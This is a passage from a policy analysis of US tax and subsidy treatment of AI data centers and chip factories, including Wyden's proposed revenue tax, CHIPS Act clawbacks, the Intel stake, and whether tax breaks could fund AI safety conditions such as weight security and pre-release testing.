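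This exception doesn't support a compute tax today, when companies and their shareholders own the servers. A second exception is closer to current conditions. Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on the normal return becomes worthwhile as a way to reduce inequality in a version of the model where labor no longer matters and governments can't raise consumption taxes far enough. The United States has no national consumption tax, so Congress would have to create one to follow their preferred plan.

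### Spillovers and national security

The economic case for a subsidy is that inventors don't capture all the benefits of what they invent. Suppose a better training method would cost a lab $100 million to develop, and would be worth $60 million to the lab and $90 million to everyone who copies it. The lab won't fund the research, even though the total benefit is $150 million. With a subsidy of $40 million or more, it would. Lautz and colleagues cite a large body of economic research that finds such spillovers from new technology, and note that governments use this evidence to justify tax breaks for research.

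The argument fits research much better than hardware. Other companies can copy a training method without taking it away from the lab, but two companies can't use the same GPU at once. A cloud provider that buys servers to run a chatbot charges customers for the service, so the provider and its customers get most of the benefit. Servers do create spillovers when researchers use them for experiments whose results reach other people. But a subsidy for all servers also pays for much ordinary commercial use, while a research credit or free time on a public machine can support the experiments alone.

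Chip factories are an intermediate case. A manufacturer learns by producing, and some of that knowledge reaches other firms when engineers change jobs or suppliers improve their tools. That would justify some support for making chips in a new place, but not a particular rate such as 35%.

Senator Wyden's plan to end research credits for data centers conflicts with the spillover argument. The plan's supporters might reply that a credit like the one Meta claims, for equipment in a working data center, doesn't always pay for research. A tighter definition of research would deal with that problem without ending support for real experiments.

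National security is another reason for a subsidy. When TSMC chooses between building in Arizona and Taiwan, it considers its own costs and risks, but not the harm an interrupted chip supply would do to the US military or the rest of the economy. A subsidy can correct for this. Supporters apply the same argument to data centers, because a government that expects AI to matter for defense may want the machines in its own country, under its own laws and beyond the reach of a hostile state.

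This argument is strong for factories, though it supports paying for spare capacity and a second source of supply rather than for maximum output. It is weaker for servers. A tax break for data centers in Virginia doesn't reduce the country's dependence on chips from Taiwan, and may increase it by raising orders for those chips. The United States already leads the world in AI computing power, and its tax breaks explain very little of that lead. If the military needs a secure data center, the government can specify and buy one. A general tax break pays mostly for commercial data centers that companies would have built in the United States anyway.

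### Whether the tax code favors machines over workers

A neutral tax system would also treat machines and workers alike. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo concluded that the US system favors machines. They estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5–33.5% on labor, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

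Suppose an employer pays a worker $50,000 plus $3,825 in payroll tax, and an AI service could do the same job for $52,000. The employer saves $1,825 by switching. But the worker also pays $3,825 in payroll tax, so was willing to do the job for $46,175 or less in take-home pay. If the worker doesn't find another job, the job now costs the economy $52,000 instead of $46,175, and the government loses $7,650 in payroll tax.

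Acemoglu and his co-authors think the tax code often leads firms to replace workers with machines that add little to productivity. They calculated that better-balanced taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%. If Congress couldn't rebalance those taxes, they would support an additional tax on automation.

The 2025 tax law restored the full write-off that the 5% estimate depended on, making the low tax rate on equipment permanent. The Congressional Research Service's current figure of 1.8% comes from a different method. The law also made lower tax rates on work permanent, according to the Tax Foundation, so it reduced taxes on both equipment and work.

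The gap matters more for public revenue if AI replaces many workers. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, and that the economy could grow while the tax base shrinks. According to ITEP figures he cites, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

However, a tax on servers is an imprecise way to close the gap. Acemoglu and his co-authors published their estimates before ChatGPT existed, and they measured equipment and software in general. A tax on GPUs would apply equally to AI that replaces workers and to AI that may mostly do work people couldn't have done by hand, such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, two uses ITIF cites. The gap comes mainly from payroll and income taxes on workers and from the deduction for interest. The write-off only puts servers on the same footing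 as salaries, which employers deduct as soon as they pay them. Lower payroll taxes would narrow the gap without requiring anyone to decide which machines replace people.

Korinek and Lockwood generally oppose taxing productive capital, but they see a role for a tax that steers companies toward technology that helps workers. They cite work in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that such a tax can be worthwhile when redistributing income afterward is costly. The tax would stop working once AI could do nearly everything, because little human work would be left to support.

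### Making data centers pay for harm to others

Economists of most schools accept corrective taxes, which charge a company for harm it does to others. If a data center's noise and pollution cost its neighbors $3 million a year, an annual tax of $3 million makes the owner take that cost into account. Korinek and Lockwood include taxes on such harms among the standard lessons of public finance. They argue only against compute taxes meant to raise revenue, and explicitly set aside harms from AI, including existential risk.

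The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff list higher energy prices, strained water supplies, noise and the loss of land for housing and farming as problems. They also expect AI to cause large upheavals in the workforce. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* adds that tax breaks take money from public schools, which depend heavily on property tax. Ending the tax breaks would stop that loss without a new tax.

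Some of the other harms are also poor reasons for a corrective tax. When a data center outbids a housing developer for land, the seller gets richer and the developer poorer. That may matter for housing policy, but it isn't a loss in the same sense as polluted air. Drained aquifers, noise and grid upgrades that other customers pay for are better reasons for a tax.

A corrective tax works best when reducing the harm lowers the tax. Suppose two data centers each take in $100 million a year, and one of them recycles its water and brings its own power supply. A 3% tax on revenue charges both $3 million, so it gives neither owner a reason to reduce the harm. A tax on electricity or water would charge the cleaner one less.

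Virginia's new electricity tax comes closer to this design. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes electricity use as a reasonable stand-in for the harm. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a similar federal tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 200-megawatt campus running at full power would owe about $17.5 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $8.2 billion it costs to build.

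An electricity tax is the same for coal and solar power, and the same whether or not neighbors' electricity bills rise. To address the effect on bills, Public Citizen would adjust the tax each year for owners who cut residential electricity rates by at least 1%. A regulator could also make data centers pay directly for the power lines they need.

States also harm one another when they bid for the same data center. Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would impose a 100% federal tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centers, including sales tax exemptions for servers, according to the Tax Foundation. If a state waived $60 million in tax, the company would owe the Treasury $60 million, so the exemption would no longer attract companies. The act would end the bidding, but it would also penalize states for exempting servers on the same terms as factory machines, a policy that supporters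 of neutrality consider good tax design.

### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

Wyden's proposed excise tax is the most detailed federal plan for taxing data centers. His staff's August white paper describes a tax on data center operators' gross receipts, meaning revenue before costs are subtracted, at "a low single-digit rate". The tax would not cover internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments or small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers.

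Older equipment would also reduce the tax, except for the largest companies. If $1 million of a data center's $5 million in assets went into use before 2024, the operator's tax bill would fall by 20%.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as revenue when a company uses its own servers, as Google does to run Gemini, because it doesn't bill itself for them. The staff would calculate a minimum revenue figure by adding up the data center's costs, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and then adding a typical profit for the technology industry. If those costs came to $1 billion a year and the markup was 20%, the company would pay tax on at least $1.2 billion. The white paper proposes applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also cover data centers that sell more than half their services to a customer spending at least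 $2 billion a year on such services, which would bring in the largest AI labs.

A low tax rate on revenue can be a high rate on profit. Suppose an operator has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million. A 4% tax on revenue takes $4 million, which is 40% of its $10 million profit. If costs are $98 million, the same tax takes 200% of its $2 million profit.

Michel calculated the effect of a 3% tax on revenue for a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. The data center would owe $6.6 million, or 20% of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of profit, total taxes would reach 100%. With a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places he studied. His figures leave out the deduction that companies can usually take for business taxes. Deducting the tax from income taxed at the 21%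 federal rate would reduce the added burden in his main example from 20% of profit to about 16%.

Michel also objects that the tax would take the largest share of profit from the least profitable operators. Wyden's staff want it to fall mainly on hyperscalers, which would pay most of it because they have most of the data centers. But neoclouds with thin margins would lose a larger share of their profit, and the exemptions for small operators would protect only some of them.

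Michel overstates the tax's effect in suggesting that it could end new data center development. The $1 billion cluster from the earlier calculations has to earn $353 million in its first year to break even. With a 3% tax on revenue, it would have to earn $364 million, almost the same as if Congress ended the write-off. Wyden wants both changes, which would raise the figure to about $376 million, or 6.6% more. If companies buy 0.6% fewer servers for each 1% increase in cost, the two changes together would reduce purchases by about 4%.

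The tax sounds much more alarming as a share of profit because profit is a small part of revenue. An operator that can raise its prices by about 3% recovers the whole tax. During a shortage like the current one, it may not be able to, so the tax would come mostly out of its unusually high profits, and Wyden's staff have the better argument about who pays. Once servers are plentiful, customers would pay most of the tax, which favors ITIF's argument.

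The staff's main reason for the tax is that companies profiting from the boom should pay for the disruption it causes. They think a tax on revenue would raise money steadily and be practical to administer. Alongside the draft bill, Wyden released a separate proposal, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, to strengthen unemployment insurance and pay "Transition Wages" to workers who retrain after AI displaces them. The Senate Finance Committee presents the excise tax as a way to fund help for workers. The plan's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won control of the House and Senate, though President Trump could still veto it.

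### Deciding what a tax is for

The day after the white paper appeared, Gordon and Patel criticized the whole debate for jumping to the question "which tax?" In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, they ask lawmakers to decide first what they want to accomplish, and then whether a tax can do it.

Taxing AI hardware to raise money conflicts with taxing it to slow AI down, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. If buyers respond to price as assumed above, a 5% tax on $100 billion of computing would reduce purchases by about 3% and raise $4.9 billion. A tax meant to halve purchases would have to more than triple the price. Wyden's plan would therefore gain very little time for AI safety. Even if its full effect reached every developer, 4% less hardware would delay progress by about ten days at the recent pace.

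Gordon and Patel think higher taxes on capital income in general would do more for both workers and the budget. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI might affect federal debt. On current projections, the debt will grow from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In the study's scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39–49 percentage points, to about 126% at best. The reduction is largest when income shifts from workers to owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share of GDP.

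This advice can fit with Korinek and Lockwood's, depending on which capital taxes rise. If Congress kept the write-off and raised the corporate tax rate, the extra tax would fall mainly on rents, at least for investments that shareholders fund. Replacing the write-off with a longer depreciation schedule would tax the normal return as well.

### Side effects and targets

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about how AI affects people who neither sell nor buy it. If its discoveries spread widely and growth brings in revenue for everyone, companies build too little hardware, and a subsidy could help. If AI mostly eliminates jobs, strains local resources and creates risks that companies don't bear, they build too much. No study has added up all these effects. Treating hardware like other capital is a sensible default for someone who thinks they roughly cancel out or can't tell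 whether the net effect is good or bad.

People who agree about the side effects can still disagree about whether hardware is the right thing to tax. Owners can't easily hide a large data center from a tax collector, because it is visible from space and hard to move once it is running. A hardware tax would also roughly track the demand a data center places on the power grid, which grows with the number of servers. But job losses and misuse depend on what people do with the models, and a tax on GPUs can't separate good uses from harmful ones, since a hospital and a fraudster renting the same GPU would pay the same tax.

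## Conditions attached to subsidies

A government can attach conditions to a subsidy, whereas a tax on GPUs applies to every owner alike. The government can require a chipmaker to limit its expansion in China, or an AI developer to protect its models from theft. Such a condition needs a rule, someone to check whether the company follows it, and a penalty if it doesn't.

Companies can decline a subsidy, so its value limits the conditions a government can attach. Suppose a tax break is worth $10 million to a company. If meeting the condition costs $4 million, the company accepts and is $6 million better off. If it costs $12 million, the company turns down the tax break and carries on as before.

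A company that accepts the subsidy also needs a reason to meet its conditions. Suppose the only penalty is repaying the $10 million, and officials have a one-in-four chance of noticing a violation. Breaking the rule then costs the company $2.5 million on average, less than the $4 million it would spend to comply. The government would have to check more often or raise the penalty above $16 million. In Texas, where the penalty is repayment of the waived sales tax, six of the first 20 data centers the state audited had broken the terms.

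### Clawbacks for expanding in China

A chipmaker that claims the Section 48D credit must not materially expand its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after the subsidized property enters use. If it does, it has to repay the whole credit on that property, no matter when in the ten years it expands, and it can't claim the credit for the year of the expansion. The Internal Revenue Service's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024) gives the example of a company that claims $250,000 on a $1 million purchase, expands the following year and owes all $250,000. At today's 35% rate, a company with $10 billion of qualifying property would owe $3.5 billion.

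Building a new factory counts as a material expansion, as does adding cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space that raises an existing factory's capacity by more than 5% over the period. A company can still raise output from its existing space. The rules are looser for older types of chip, for which a company may build a new plant if at least 85% of the output, by value, goes into products used in one of the restricted countries. A company that breaks the rule can avoid the penalty by abandoning the expansion within 45 days of a notice from the tax authority.

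The Commerce Department enforces a similar ten-year rule for CHIPS Act grants. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies must notify the department of planned expansions and that the department can recover the full award. Grant recipients also can't do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organizations, or license it to them. These limits can be stricter than export controls, so a company could still lose its grant over a deal that qualifies for an export license.

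Outsiders can't easily tell whether the clawbacks have worked. US tax returns are confidential, so the tax authority could recover a credit without announcing it. The first eligible property entered use in 2023, so no ten-year period ends before 2033. And a company that doesn't expand in China may be responding to export controls or weak demand rather than the threat of repayment.

### Shares in return for Intel's grants

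Intel's grant agreement of November 2024 tied payments to construction milestones and gave the government a right to part of the cash flow from very profitable projects. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the Commerce Department dropped both terms nine months later, along with workforce rules that went beyond what the law required. Intel received $5.7 billion at once.

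In return, the government got 433.3 million Intel shares at about $20.50 each. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reported that the $8.9 billion price would come from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid.

Taxpayers now gain if Intel's share price rises, but the government has little say in what Intel does. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government also gave up its power to withhold money until construction progressed, even though Intel's Ohio factory was already years behind schedule.

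One part of the deal still works like a condition. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. If the shares were then trading at $50, the government would gain about $7 billion, mostly at other shareholders' expense. The right to buy would be worth little if the shares were trading below $20, so the penalty is weakest when Intel is in trouble, which may be when it is most tempted to sell its foundry stake.

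Intel may not have been free to refuse the deal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit, first reported by WIRED. According to the documents, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to think of the talks as a negotiation, and the board found the proposed terms unattractive. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

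If the shareholder is right, Intel had to weigh the possible loss of the administration's goodwill as well as the value of the grants. A government can impose much harsher conditions on a company that fears losing its goodwill. But other companies may then trust grant agreements less, since a later administration might demand new terms before it pays.

The deal also provides limited evidence on compliance. Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, roughly the size of its original award. This figure is self-reported and covers only spending, not whether Intel finished the factories on time.

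### Security terms on federal land

None of the conditions on chip factories concerns the safety of AI models. President Biden came closest to such a condition in an order of January 14, 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for data centers capable of training the most advanced models. The leases were to include several terms that AI safety advocates also want:

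| Aim | What the order required | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | Follow security standards for everything at the site, including weights | Officials still had to choose the standards |
| Test models for serious risks | Sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on research and evaluations | A model didn't have to pass any test |
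| Tell the government about large training runs | Describe planned training when applying for the site | No regular reports on each run |
| Share computing power | Plan to offer spare capacity to start-ups and small firms | Nothing reserved for safety research |

Companies had to pay fair market value for the leased land and cover the government's costs, so the leases were not a subsidy in the usual sense. The companies would have gained mainly from faster permits and access to sites with good power connections. During a power shortage, these advantages could be worth more than a tax break. The write-off on the computing equipment in a typical $8.2 billion campus is worth about $140 million, and a company might well earn more than that by opening the campus a year early.

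President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the target date for starting construction, so no data center operated under its terms. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers large projects loans, grants and tax incentives. It refers to national security in general but sets no terms for protecting or testing models. Federal money can trigger a federal environmental review, but the new order presumes that support for less than half of a project's cost does not.

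The government still leases land for data centers. According to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the Energy Department sought bids for four sites and planned to judge the bidders on their technology, finances and permitting plans. In July 2026 it chose Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes plans to generate more electricity than the campus needs. It mentions no terms on model security, though the lease could contain some.

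The government could also still ask for such terms at Savannah River, South Carolina. *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that Amentum had won only the right to negotiate a lease.

### Which tax breaks could pay for a safety condition

Some proposals would attach conditions to public support more broadly. For example, Marciniak's conditions concern access to computing power, and Leahey's concern disclosure and public benefits. Senator Warner's green-building rule is also a condition on a tax break, but his safety rule for AI models is in a separate bill and would regulate the models directly.

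Congress could instead make a tax break for servers depend on AI safety. The table shows the highest cost a profitable company would accept in return for each tax break, if its servers would just break even without it. The last column assumes a security standard that costs $100 million after tax, however many servers the company owns.

| Tax break | Largest share of computing power the company would give away | Smallest server purchase that justifies the $100 million standard |
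|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off | 3.2% | $3.8 billion |
| 6.25% sales tax exemption | 5.9% | $2.0 billion |
| Hypothetical 35% credit | 35% | $360 million |

Any of these tax breaks could cover the cost of a rule reserving 1% of a cluster for safety researchers. Reporting large training runs should cost even less. Giving away computing power costs more during a shortage, when it is worth more. If the servers earned 50% more than they needed to break even, the write-off would cover the cost of reserving only about 2% of the cluster.

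A tax break is a weaker incentive to meet a security standard when the standard is expensive. A hyperscaler could spread a $100 million compliance cost over tens of billions of dollars of servers, but a smaller company would forgo the tax break and not have to meet the standard. The condition would then add to the advantages large companies already have. Congress could reduce this problem by setting lighter standards for smaller clusters, though a small cluster can still hold the weights of a powerful model.

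The company that gets the tax break may not be the one that develops the model. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so a condition on server owners would apply to OpenAI only if the owners wrote the same requirement into their contracts with it. A lab that owns its servers but makes no profit may not benefit from the write-off, in which case it could ignore the condition without losing anything.

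The write-off is also difficult to claw back, because the extra tax the company has saved compared with the ordinary five-year schedule shrinks over time. On a $1 billion cluster, it falls from $168 million after the first year to $60 million after the third and zero after the sixth. From that point, a clawback that returned the company to the ordinary schedule would recover nothing unless Congress added interest or a fine.

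The 35% credit could support much stricter conditions, but it could also bring AI progress forward by several months if chips were plentiful. To favor the credit, someone who wants more time for safety work would have to believe that the conditions were worth more than the time lost. Land with a good power supply looks like a better thing to offer in exchange for conditions, because the government can offer it to selected projects without subsidizing every server in the country.

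### Conditions or regulation

Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, shows what direct regulation might look like. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most capable models to give the National Security Agency access to each model at least 21 days before release, and to register each one publicly. The agency would test the model and share guidance, but it could not block the release or make the developer fix a problem. Such testing is currently voluntary, under an order that President Trump issued in June 2026.

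The act would cover every developer that releases such a model in the US market, including those that get no public money. This is the main advantage of regulation over a subsidy condition, which a developer with something to hide can avoid by refusing the subsidy. But a fine can also be too small to matter. The act's minimum fine for refusing access is $100,000 a day, or about 0.4% of the revenue from a model that brings in $10 billion a year.

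Congress has to approve a new condition on a tax break, just as it would a new regulation, so the condition isn't necessarily faster to adopt. Writing the detailed rules also takes time. The Treasury didn't publish its final clawback rules for the Section 48D credit until October 2024, more than two years after Congress created the credit. An agency can act much faster when it negotiates a lease or grant, because it can put a security requirement in the contract.

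Tax officials are used to checking what a company paid for a server and when the server was put into use. Judging whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights requires different skills. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the factory credit by requiring the Treasury to work with the Commerce and Defense departments to decide which foreign expansions count. For a safety condition, a technical agency could inspect the data center and issue a certificate, and the tax authority would only have to check that the owner had one. The technical agency would still need enough staff and access to the models.

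Events in 2025 suggest that any safety requirement will last longer if Congress writes it into law. Trump canceled Biden's lease terms six months after Biden issued them, and the Commerce Department released Intel from its milestones after nine months. But the department agreed to treat Intel's obligations as discharged (2025) only as far as the law allowed, so the CHIPS Act's restrictions on expansion and joint research in certain foreign countries stayed in force.

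Even a condition set in law can end with the subsidy it is attached to. If Congress lets the Section 48D credit expire, the owners of factories built later will have no credit on those factories to lose by expanding in China. If Congress tied model security to the write-off, later ending the write-off for data centers would also end the security rule, unless Congress passed it again as a regulation.
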